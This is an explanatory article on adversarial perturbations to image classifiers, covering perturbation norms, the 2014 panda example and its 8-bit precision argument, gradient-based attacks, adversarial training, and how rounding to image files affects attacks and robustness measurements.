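# Must adversarial perturbations be imperceptible? Pixel precision, human perception and the definition of robustness

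## What an adversarial perturbation is and how its size is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph, the model is an image classifier (a program that names what a picture shows), and the change is so slight that a person comparing both versions on a screen sees no difference. Most research on image classifiers still considers only small changes and defines a model as robust to the extent that they don't alter its answers.

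Researchers disagree about whether an adversarial perturbation must be invisible and, if not, how large it can be. One early argument, based on the precision of image files, is that a model should not respond to differences finer than the file can store. Another, based on human eyesight, is that a model should treat two pictures alike if people cannot tell them apart. Some researchers require only that the correct answer stay the same, whether or not the change is visible. These arguments lead to different limits, and so to different definitions of robustness.

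### From a picture to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture h pixels high and w pixels wide has h × w brightness values, and a colour picture has three times as many because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked Inception v3, a classifier that takes colour pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers each.

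Many image files store each pixel value in 8 bits, which allows 256 whole numbers, from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness). Software that saves an image has to round anything in between, which is called quantisation. Researchers usually divide the stored values by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. The smallest difference the file can store, one pixel step, is then 1/255, or about 0.004. The classifier computes with much finer numbers, so an attacker who can give it numbers directly can use values that an 8-bit file can't store.

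The classifier uses the list of pixel values to compute a score for each class. It then rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which researchers read as probabilities, and outputs the class with the highest probability as its label. Training uses a loss, a number that is higher when the classifier gives the correct class a lower probability. It adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower the loss on a fixed set of images. An attack instead changes the image to raise the loss, leaving the parameters fixed.

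### Three norms

For example, a greyscale picture of four pixels has stored values 100, 100, 200 and 50, and an attacker changes them to 103, 100, 196 and 50. The perturbation is the list of differences, (3, 0, −4, 0). There are three common ways to measure its size as a single number.

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value, ignoring its sign: here 4. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole list, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The L0 norm is the number of values that changed, which is 2. On the scale from 0 to 1 the L-infinity and L2 norms become 4/255 and 5/255, while the L0 norm, being a count, is still 2. (For colour pictures Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once, however many of its three values change; other work counts each value separately.)

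The norms can disagree about which of two changes is the bigger, as two further perturbations of the same picture show:

| Perturbation, in pixel steps | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −4, 0) | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| (4, 4, 4, 4) | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| (0, 7, 0, 0) | 7 | 7 | 1 |

Of the three changes, the one to a single pixel is the largest under L-infinity and the smallest under L0. The gaps are much wider in a full-sized picture. Moving every value of an Inception v3 input by one pixel step gives an L-infinity norm of only 1/255 but an L2 norm of about 2.03, about twice the L2 norm of turning one value from black to white.

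Most work on images uses L-infinity. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gave a reason for preferring it to L2, using the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. With the 1s left out, the closest pair of different digits under L2 was a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83. Random noise of up to 0.3 on each pixel moved a 4 by 4.8, although it remained a 4. Under L-infinity, the noise is the smaller change, as it should be, at 0.3 compared with 0.76 for the closest pair of different digits. A cap on each pixel stops the attacker from concentrating the whole perturbation in a few pixels to erase or draw a stroke.

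None of the norms measures how noticeable a change is to people. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change to a viewer but, for most pictures, is a large change in any of these norms.

### Attack, defence and score

The standard attack is an optimisation problem. Given an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that makes the model's loss L as large as possible without exceeding a budget ε:

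maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use projected gradient descent to approximate the worst perturbation within the budget. The attack starts from a random point within the budget, finds whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, moves every value a little in that direction, and pulls back any that exceed the limit. It repeats these steps until the loss levels off. The result is not guaranteed to be the worst perturbation the budget allows, but when they restarted the search 100,000 times on single images, the final losses were close together.

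Adversarial training runs this search during training. At each step, the attack perturbs the training images, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images, with their original labels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made this fast enough to be practical. In one network, it cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The resistance does not extend far beyond the kind of change used in training. Goodfellow reported in 2018 that defences did not generalise outside the norm limit they had been built for. A badly chosen budget therefore affects what the model learns to disregard, as well as distorting the test.

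Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. A better attack can only lower it, so published figures tend to be too high. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that later work had shown to be weaker than first reported. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark, aims to prevent such overestimates by running the same ensemble of attacks, AutoAttack, on every model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses 98 RobustBench models published between 2018 and 2024 and tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The L-infinity budget is 8/255, which means each pixel value can change by at most eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The models' robust accuracy averages 53.44%. The most robust one classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% of attacked ones, a drop of about 18 points.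 The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on unaltered pictures.

### Why research settled on small changes

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces attacks on learned classifiers to work on spam filters from 2004 onward, and credits two groups with independently finding, in 2013, how to construct them by gradient methods. One of those groups, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), gave the field its vocabulary and its interest in tiny changes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they posed the attack the other way round from the formula above. They picked an image and a wrong label, then searched for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would produce that label.

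They succeeded with every sample they tried on every network they studied. The networks included several digit classifiers and AlexNet, then a leading photograph classifier. In the examples they displayed, AlexNet labelled every original correctly and every altered version "ostrich". The average distortion across 64 such examples was 0.0065, which is about 1.7 pixel steps if 1 is full brightness.

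Small adversarial changes fooled the networks more often than much larger random noise did, so the size of the change does not explain the errors. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the networks still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. A fairly large share of the adversarial images also fooled networks with a different design or separate training data.

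The argument rested on Szegedy and colleagues' stated assumption that an imperceptibly small change does not normally alter what a picture shows. On that assumption, a changed label must be a mistake, and nobody needs to look at the altered picture to determine the correct one. Invisibility made the finding striking, and it was also the reason to believe that the correct label had not changed. But a visible change can leave the correct label the same too.

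### A narrow and a broad definition

The narrow definition of an adversarial example follows the 2013 experiments. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) starts with an input x that the model f classifies correctly and defines an adversarial example as an input x* with f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that some papers drop the requirement that the model classify x correctly.

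OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), by Ian Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and four co-authors, defines an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The input does not have to be a modified version of an original, or close to one. Goodfellow, who coined the term while working on the 2013 paper, later defended this wider usage with a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, taken to confuse a classifier, which tagged it only as "material". He counts the photograph as an adversarial example even though no one had perturbed it. The standard is correct behaviour, and human judgement is only the best available approximation of it, since people fall for illusions too. The attack also need not succeed, because if only successes counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be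 100% by definition.

The definition in NIST's current glossary, "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior", falls somewhere between the two. It sets no limit on size or visibility, but the sample must be modified and the attack must work, so a strict reading excludes the apple.

The narrow definition has lasted mostly because it is easy to apply, even if the broad one is closer to what people worry about. Under the broad definition, an input is a mistake when the model's answer differs from the oracle label, the correct label of that input, which in practice has to come from human judges. Under the narrow one, the researcher copies the label from the original picture and assumes it still holds. Carlini and colleagues add that a precise limit makes claims about a defence falsifiable. They concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but think it almost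 certain that a model which fails within them will also fail under more realistic attacks. Gilmer and colleagues are more sceptical that testing within norm limits has much to do with security, and the dispute depends on what actual attackers need.

Even researchers who use the same norm disagree about what the budget is for. Mądry and colleagues choose the permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity. On this view, the budget should stop at about the point where people begin to notice the change. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the changes should be imperceptible. He wants ε to be as large as possible without changing the correct class, so that a test covers more of the possible inputs. This limit can be much larger than the perceptual one.

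### Four limits that are easy to confuse

"Small" can stand for at least four conditions on a perturbation, and evidence about one of them is often no evidence about the others.

A change is below storage precision if it is smaller than one pixel step. For example, if a stored value of 100 is raised by 0.3 of a step and the picture is saved as an 8-bit file, the file still holds 100. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy rely on this limit when they claim that it is not rational for a classifier to respond to such a change.

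A change is indistinguishable if a person comparing the original with the altered version cannot tell them apart. Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3 by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, and describe the result as impossible to detect by eye. Flipping that bit turns a 100 into a 101, which is a whole pixel step, so an invisible change can be large enough for an image file to store. The largest change that stays invisible depends on the viewer. Gilmer and colleagues mention the time available and the motivation to look for differences.

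An input is non-suspicious if a person who sees only the altered version takes it for an ordinary one. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a building that keeps a list of banned people's faces. Cameras check every face against the list, and guards watch for anything odd. To get past the guards, a disguise has to look like a real, mostly uncovered face. The difference from the person's undisguised face could be obvious in a side-by-side comparison, but the guards don't know the banned faces and have no photograph to compare.

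A change is label-preserving if the correct answer stays the same, however obvious the change is. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match and crop the picture or film a television screen to get past an automatic copyright filter. Anyone can see the alteration, but viewers do not mind because it is still the same match.

An altered input can also look ordinary even though its correct label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 of its 784 pixels change. Someone who sees only the result reads a 5 and has little reason to suspect that it was altered. The change is small in the L0 norm, and a model that has learned to ignore changes of that size will still classify the image as a 3, which is now wrong.

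## The 2014 panda image and the argument from 8-bit pixels

The best-known adversarial image is a photograph of a panda. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues changed its pixels so slightly that the two versions look the same, but the classifier GoogLeNet labelled the new version a gibbon. GoogLeNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) reports that an ensemble of seven versions of GoogLeNet won that year's ImageNet classification contest.

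People mostly reproduce the panda image to show how easily a network makes a mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues also used it to illustrate an argument about what a classifier should ignore. The argument starts from the precision with which an image file records each pixel.

### The argument from precision

Set out as numbered steps, the argument is:

1. Digital images often use only 8 bits for each pixel value, and so lose any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range.
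2. If a perturbation changes every pixel by less than that, the original and the altered picture differ only in detail that the sensor or the file would have discarded.
3. When classes are well separated, such detail has no bearing on which class a picture belongs to.
4. A classifier should therefore give both pictures the same label.

The third step is partly a reconstruction. Goodfellow and colleagues write only that they expect the same label "for problems with well-separated classes". They need this condition because any classifier that uses more than one label has to change its label somewhere. If someone fades a panda picture into a gibbon picture in steps smaller than 1/255, the label changes at one of those steps, and it would be odd to call that a mistake. The argument only works if there is a gap between pictures of real pandas and real gibbons where the label can change.

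The second step covers real cases. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a free collection of attack programs, mentions perturbations that fool a model with 32-bit inputs but are lost in an 8-bit version of the picture.

The argument also gave researchers a reason to measure perturbations by the L-infinity norm. A file rounds each pixel separately, so the largest change to any one pixel determines whether the perturbation is below the file's precision. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call this choice "reasonable but arbitrary". A change of ε to one corner pixel has the same L-infinity norm as a change of ε to every pixel, but a viewer would not think them equally large.

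### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why classifiers fail this standard begins with the simplest kind, a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, x the picture and η the perturbation, the score of the altered picture is

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

The attacker controls only the last term. No pixel may change by more than ε, so the attacker does best by raising every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. In symbols, η = ε sign(w). Each pixel then adds ε times the size of its weight. With n pixel values and an average weight size of m, the score rises by

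w · η = ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε m n

For example, the four weights 0.5, −1, 2 and −0.5 have an average size of 1. With ε = 0.1, the attacker's changes are 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1. The score rises by 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.4, which is 0.1 × 1 × 4.

The largest change to any pixel stays at ε however many pixels there are, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, n. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to steganography, which means hiding one message inside another. The model responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights, even though the rest of the picture is far stronger.

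Goodfellow and colleagues think that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train, and on this view the same property makes them easy to fool. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples sit in improbable pockets scattered through the space of images, as rational numbers are scattered among the reals. Others had suspected that deep networks were too nonlinear.

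"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" offers some evidence that adversarial examples result from networks behaving almost linearly. As a handwritten digit was moved further in the attack direction, the network's class scores changed along nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels filled a long unbroken stretch rather than isolated pockets. The paper also tested a radial basis function network, a nonlinear model whose confidence falls with distance from a stored centre. The attack still caused errors on 55.4% of digits, but the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for a more conventional network.

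### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single list of weights from pixels to score. Close to any given picture, though, its loss J behaves roughly like a linear function, and the gradient ∇J takes the place of the weights. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η · ∇J(x)

The reasoning from the linear case then gives the most damaging perturbation under this approximation:

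η = ε sign(∇J(x))

In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker runs the network on the picture, works backwards through it once to get the gradient, and moves every pixel value up or down by ε. Szegedy and colleagues' search took far more computation.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, no perturbation within the budget does more damage than the one this method finds. For deep networks the method only approximates the worst perturbation, and Mądry and colleagues' attack improves the approximation by taking many smaller steps. Still, one step is often enough to fool a network. With ε = 0.1 on a rescaled version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, a network mislabelled 87% of the attacked pictures and assigned its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

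### Whether a file could hold the panda's perturbation

Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed the panda image with an ε of .007, which they wrote in the caption corresponds to the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, describes the same perturbation as smaller than 1/255 of the range and therefore impossible to save in a standard 8-bit PNG file.

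The first description makes the change equal to one pixel step, and the second makes it smaller. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, both descriptions would be wrong, because .007 would be nearly two steps.

The descriptions can be reconciled if GoogLeNet used a different scale. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* describes the input as 224 by 224 pixels in three colours "with mean subtraction", but gives no numerical range. *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet*, a later implementation in the machine-learning library PyTorch, does give one. Its pretrained version converts each pixel value p from a 0-to-1 scale to (p − 0.5)/0.5, which runs from −1 to 1. That range is 2 units wide, so one pixel step is 2/255, or about .0078, and a change of .007 is 0.89 of a step.

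If the 2014 experiment used this scale, the change was slightly smaller than the smallest bit, so both descriptions are roughly right. This is the most likely reading, but the PyTorch code did not produce the panda image, and neither paper states the range. Alternatively, ε may have been .0078, with the last digit cut off in the caption. The change would then have been exactly one step, which an 8-bit file could store.

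Elsayed and colleagues' conclusion about the PNG file needs a qualification even for a change of 0.89 of a step. The file could not store the change exactly, but software that rounds to the nearest whole number would turn 100.89 into 101, enlarging the perturbation instead of erasing it. They also use the file's limit to explain why the change is imperceptible, but whether a file can store a change is a separate question from whether a person can see it.

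### Rounding one pixel and rounding a sum

The argument's second step has a more serious weakness. The precision of one pixel does not limit the precision of a sum over many pixels, such as a linear classifier's score. A shopper who rounds every price on a long bill to the nearest dollar may be off by up to 50 cents on each item, but the total will be nearly right because the upward and downward errors mostly cancel.

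GoogLeNet's input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose that a linear score gives each of them a weight of either 1 or −1, and measure everything in pixel steps. Rounding a value to the nearest step causes an error between −0.5 and 0.5. If the errors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, each has a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.289. The standard deviation of the total error is √n times as large:

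√150,528 × 0.289 ≈ 112 steps

Now suppose that an attacker also changes each value by half a step, which is no more than rounding can do, but always in the direction that raises the score. The score shifts by

150,528 × 0.5 = 75,264 steps

This is 672 times the standard deviation that random rounding produces. The ratio is √(3n) when all weights have the same size and lower when they differ. It would be about 536 for weights that follow a bell curve and 1.7 for a score that depends on a single pixel.

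Random rounding would essentially never produce a shift of 672 standard deviations. A stored picture can therefore record a property of the whole scene much more precisely than it records any one pixel. If a lamp brightens a textured scene by half a step everywhere, about half of the stored values go up by one, and the file's average brightness rises by about half a step. A program built to detect the brighter lamp should respond to this change, even though the light reaching each pixel changed by less than the file's precision.

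The second step of the argument does hold for a picture that is already stored in a file. Its pixel values are whole numbers, so if an attacker changes each by less than 0.5, rounding restores the original exactly. The original's label therefore still applies, and nobody has to look at the altered picture to confirm it.

But then the conclusion depends on the label staying the same, and precision is only one way to ensure that. A classifier should ignore the panda's perturbation because the image still shows a panda, and it should ignore a perturbation ten times as large if the image still shows a panda after that. In the lamp example, the correct answer depends on a faint change, so the file's precision is no reason to ignore it. Goodfellow and colleagues' condition that the classes be well separated rules out tasks like the lamp, but that condition is itself an assumption about labels,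 and once it is made, the number of bits in the file adds little to the argument.

Training on pictures with random noise did little to protect networks against aligned changes when Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with handwritten digits. The noise had the same limit per pixel as the attack. Under attack, the resulting networks mislabelled 86.2% or 90.4% of the digits, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. On average, random noise has no effect on a weighted sum, so training on it rarely includes the changes an attacker would choose.

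### A minimum for models

Even where the precision argument holds, it sets only a minimum requirement, that models should ignore changes smaller than one pixel step. It leaves open how they should respond to larger changes, and it gives no reason to expect attackers to stay below one step or to test models only there.

Goodfellow and colleagues did not limit their perturbations to the size of the smallest bit. In the same paper, they attacked handwritten digits with ε = .25, about 64 pixel steps, and justified that size separately. By 2018, Goodfellow was calling attacks within a fixed norm limit a "toy game" for basic research. He would rather test on every possible input if he could label them all.

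Limiting the budget to changes smaller than the file's precision would also put the cutoff in a strange place. Carlini and Wagner's lowest-bit attack on Inception v3 changed values by a whole step, so the strict version of the argument does not cover it. It is hard to see why an error at nine-tenths of a step should count against a model when an error at a whole step does not. A developer could also defeat every attack below half a step by rounding all inputs before they reach the model, but the model itself would be just as fragile.

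### Whether more pixels make a model easier to fool

The formula ε m n implies that larger pictures are easier to attack. Tanay and Griffin dispute this, arguing that the ratio of the attacker's contribution w · η to the original score w · x is what matters. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as n grows, both quantities grow and their ratio stays constant.

They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s, which they enlarged from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, adding a little random noise at both sizes. A linear classifier trained at either size misclassified 2.7% of ordinary digits. Making it mislabel 99% of them took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly, both perturbations change each pixel by about 0.16 of the brightness range, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

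They also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each picture is 100 by 100 pixels, and its left half is random noise. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gives no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel on the right. To change its output, an attacker has to turn the right half from black through grey to white, and by then a person would classify the picture differently too. So a linear model with thousands of inputs isn't necessarily easy to fool.

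Whether the half-step attack can reverse a score depends on how well the weights line up with the picture. The earlier score has 150,528 weights of 1 or −1, and the attack changes it by 75,264 steps. On a plain grey picture in which every value is 128, if the signs of the weights are random, most of the terms cancel and the score typically has a size of about √150,528 × 128, or 49,700 steps, so the attack is enough to reverse it. If every weight is positive, nothing cancels, and the attack changes a score of about 19 million steps by 0.4%.

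In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) keep the linear explanation but correct how fast the effect grows with the number of inputs, n. Before training, software sets the weights at random, making them smaller for units with more inputs so that signals do not grow from layer to layer. The average weight magnitude m therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and ε m n grows only as √n. A 224-pixel colour picture has 49 times as many values as a 32-pixel one, so the corrected formula predicts an effect 7 times as large, rather than 49 times.

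Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √n rule for almost all common feedforward designs at the start of training. In their experiments, the dependence on input size persisted after training, but it weakened and eventually disappeared as they penalised large gradients more heavily.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a related result for untrained convolutional networks with random weights. GoogLeNet is also convolutional, but it is trained. With a probability of at least 95%, a single gradient step reverses the random network's answer to a two-way question. For most pictures, the L2 norm of that step is of the order of ‖x‖/√n, where ‖x‖ is the L2 norm of the picture. For the grey picture, this is about a third of a pixel step per value, ignoring a constant that the theorem does not specify. The proof assumes smooth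 activation functions, which excludes the popular ReLU, and a fixed number of layers that do not widen much.

For trained models, Tanay and Griffin offer a different explanation. Real pictures vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier's boundary can tilt along a direction in which the pictures hardly vary and still separate the classes almost as well, but it then lies very close to the pictures. In one of their calculations, the variance in the second direction is a millionth of the variance in the first, and tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the label of only 0.2% of the pictures. On this account, the worst adversarial examples of linear models come from overfitting, and more regularisation reduces them. Their evidence on linear models is persuasive against the claim that high dimension is enough to cause adversarial examples. It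 doesn't rule out that higher dimension makes deep networks more vulnerable, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues find.

### Accuracy at one pixel step

Ordinary classifiers still fail badly when perturbations are about as small as the precision argument requires. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) attacked several models with AutoAttack. Their smallest perturbation limit was one whole pixel step (1/255), slightly too large for the argument to strictly apply. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that each model classified correctly, averaged over five training runs. Adversarial training used perturbations of up to 8/255.

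| Pictures | Model | Ordinary training, unaltered | Ordinary training, attacked at 1/255 | Adversarial training, unaltered | Adversarial training, attacked at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels wide | ResNet-18 | 91.67 | 39.15 | 74.39 | 68.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels wide | WideResNet-34 | 93.55 | 37.51 | 83.85 | 80.07 |
| CIFAR-100, 32 pixels wide | ResNet-18 | 70.90 | 14.42 | 53.98 | 47.05 |
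| CIFAR-100, 32 pixels wide | WideResNet-34 | 74.65 | 14.09 | 57.39 | 50.67 |
| Birds, 224 pixels wide | ResNet-50 | 73.72 | 0.15 | 34.63 | 27.79 |
| Birds, 224 pixels wide | DenseNet-121 | 76.88 | 0.05 | 37.44 | 30.76 |

With ordinary training, a one-step attack cuts ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.7% to 39.2%. On the bird photographs, which have 49 times as many pixel values, ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 73.7% to 0.15%. The drop is larger on the larger images, as the dimension argument predicts.

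The comparison can't establish that the number of pixels is the cause, because too many other things differ. The bird models must tell apart 200 species, many of which look alike, whereas CIFAR-10 has ten broad classes. The bird models are also different networks, started from weights trained on ImageNet, and learned from about 6,000 pictures, compared with 50,000 for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 gives some idea of how much the task matters, because it has 100 classes but the same picture size and number of training pictures as CIFAR-10, and Redgrave and Czajka used the same networks for both. Under the one-step attack, ResNet-18 keeps 43% of its correct answers on CIFAR-10 and only 20% on CIFAR-100. Some of the collapse on the birds could therefore come from the difficulty of the task. A cleaner test would train one deep network on the same photographs at several sizes and keep everything else fixed.

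Adversarial training can make a model meet the minimum, but the model loses accuracy on unaltered photographs. On the birds, ResNet-50 then keeps about four-fifths of its correct answers under a one-step attack, but its accuracy on unaltered photographs drops from 73.7% to 34.6%. Milder versions of the training reduce accuracy less. One of them, friendly adversarial training, uses attacks only just strong enough to cause a mistake. With it, DenseNet-121 correctly classifies 60.7% of unaltered bird photographs and 51.4% of those attacked at one pixel step.

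## What happens when an attack is saved as an image file

When software saves an 8-bit picture, a pixel value that an attacker has raised from 120 to 120.4 goes back to 120, and one raised to 120.6 becomes 121.

An 8-bit image file stores pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so if the altered file differs from the original at all, at least one value differs by 1 or more. The smallest perturbation the file can store therefore has an L-infinity norm of 1/255 when pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1.

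Some software drops the fraction instead of rounding. The smallest nonzero change in a saved pixel is still 1, but a much smaller change can grow to that size. If a pixel starts at 120, a change to 119.9 is saved as 119, while a change to 120.1 is saved as 120.

*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) argues that researchers should judge attacks by their rounded results. An attacker who wants to fool a classifier with pictures on the web has to publish the pixels as bytes, but most papers let the attack output any real numbers between 0 and 1.

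### Who can still make a smaller change

Anyone who can pass numbers straight to the model can skip the file, as researchers usually do. Some file formats also hold finer values. *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists TIFF and OpenEXR, which can store fractions, and PNG, which can use 16 bits per value instead of 8. Resizing can also produce changes smaller than one step after the file is read. If software shrinks a photograph by averaging blocks of four pixels and keeps the fractions, changing one pixel in the file by one step changes the model's input by a quarter of a step.

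An attacker could also change the scene before the camera rounds anything, like the lamp that brightened a scene by half a step. Here are five pixels, measured in steps, before and after the attacker adds 0.4 to each:

| Light before | Stored before | Light after | Stored after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120.0 | 120 | 120.4 | 120 |
| 120.2 | 120 | 120.6 | 121 |
| 120.4 | 120 | 120.8 | 121 |
| 120.6 | 121 | 121.0 | 121 |
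| 120.8 | 121 | 121.2 | 121 |

Two of the five stored values go up by a full step, so the average rises by 0.4, the same amount as the light. In a picture with 150,528 values, GoogLeNet's input size, a pattern of 0.4-step changes in the light would alter about 60,000 stored values by one step each, all in the directions the attacker chose. The obstacle is the attacker's equipment rather than the rounding, because it would be very hard to control light this precisely at every pixel.

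### How attacks cope with rounding

Rounding matters most for the smallest perturbations. Carlini and Wagner note that it rarely affects the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.1, which is about 25 steps. Rounding also can't push a value past the common limit of 8/255, because that limit is a whole number of steps.

Their own attack finds much smaller changes, so they had to deal with rounding. It first searches over real numbers and rounds the result to the nearest whole values. If the rounded picture no longer fools the model, the attack searches among whole-number pictures, changing one value at a time, until it finds one that does. This search never failed. They counted success only after rounding, and the attack succeeded on all 1,000 ImageNet photographs they tested, each of which Inception v3 had originally classified correctly.

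The average L-infinity norm was 0.004, or about one step, when any wrong label counted as success. Since no stored change can be smaller than one step, most of the photographs must have needed only the minimum. The average rose to 0.006, about 1.5 steps, for a randomly chosen label and 0.01, about 2.5 steps, for the label the model ranked least likely. Carlini and Wagner also write that their lowest-bit attack can produce any label they want, but these averages do not support that claim for every picture.

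Zhang and colleagues measured how rounding affects attacks. They built an attack called boundary projection, which quickly finds a picture that fools the model, then searches along the border between two labels for a point closer to the original. Without rounding, it fooled Inception v3 every time, with an average L2 norm of 0.16. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that size would change each of the picture's 268,203 values by 0.08 of a step, and rounding would erase it.

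When the attack rounded only at the end, the average norm was 1.43. Rounding after every step let later steps correct for rounding errors, and the norm fell to 0.32. Choosing the length of each step to account for rounding reduced it to 0.28, equivalent to changing about 5,100 pixel values, or 2% of the total, by one level each. When the image is saved as a file, changing a few values by a whole level works better than changing all of them by a fraction of a level.

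Their comparison with other attacks shows how much the ranking depends on rounding. The table gives results on ImageNet photographs, with 100 gradient calculations per photograph. DDN is an earlier attack that normally rounds after every step.

| Attack | Average L2, unrounded | Average L2, rounded | Fooled within L2 of 1, unrounded | Fooled within L2 of 1, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent (L2 version) | 1.11 | 1.85 | 61% | 0% |
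| Carlini and Wagner | 1.37 | 1.70 | 23% | 0% |
| DDN | 0.28 | 0.43 | 99% | 97% |
| Boundary projection | 0.16 | 0.28 | 100% | 100% |

The comparison puts Carlini and Wagner's attack at a disadvantage, since their own tests used up to 10,000 steps per search. On handwritten digits, where every attack needs larger changes, rounding made almost no difference.

Plain rounding can still ruin an attack that wasn't designed to withstand it. Zhu and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack for 100 steps on three ImageNet classifiers and rounded the pixel values to the nearest whole number, without the repair search. Only 25% to 34% of the attacks succeeded. When they dropped the fractions instead, 75% to 82% succeeded, probably because dropping a fraction turns every small downward change into a full step, which preserves and even enlarges half of the attacker's pattern.

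Zhu and colleagues' method rounds each value up or down according to which direction helps the attack. If that fails, it moves the most influential values by another step. The method succeeded 95% to 98% of the time. Projected gradient descent, with a much larger budget, still succeeded about 96% of the time with plain rounding.

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, also found that rounding can destroy an attack, and they designed a way of rounding that preserves the attack. The problem is worst for the most fragile networks, because changes too small to survive rounding can fool them.

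In a second paper, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, treat rounding as an optimisation problem. Given a real-valued attack, they look for the whole-number perturbation ℓ that is hardest to detect but still fools the model:

minimise D(ℓ) subject to L(ℓ) < 0

Bonnet and colleagues minimise D(ℓ) + λL(ℓ). D adds up a detectability score for each altered value, which is lower in textured areas, where a small change is harder to find statistically. L is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one, so it is negative when the attack works. Even with only two choices for each of n values, there would be 2ⁿ combinations to try, so they approximate L by a linear function, which lets them choose each value separately. They then search for the smallest λ at which the network is still fooled.

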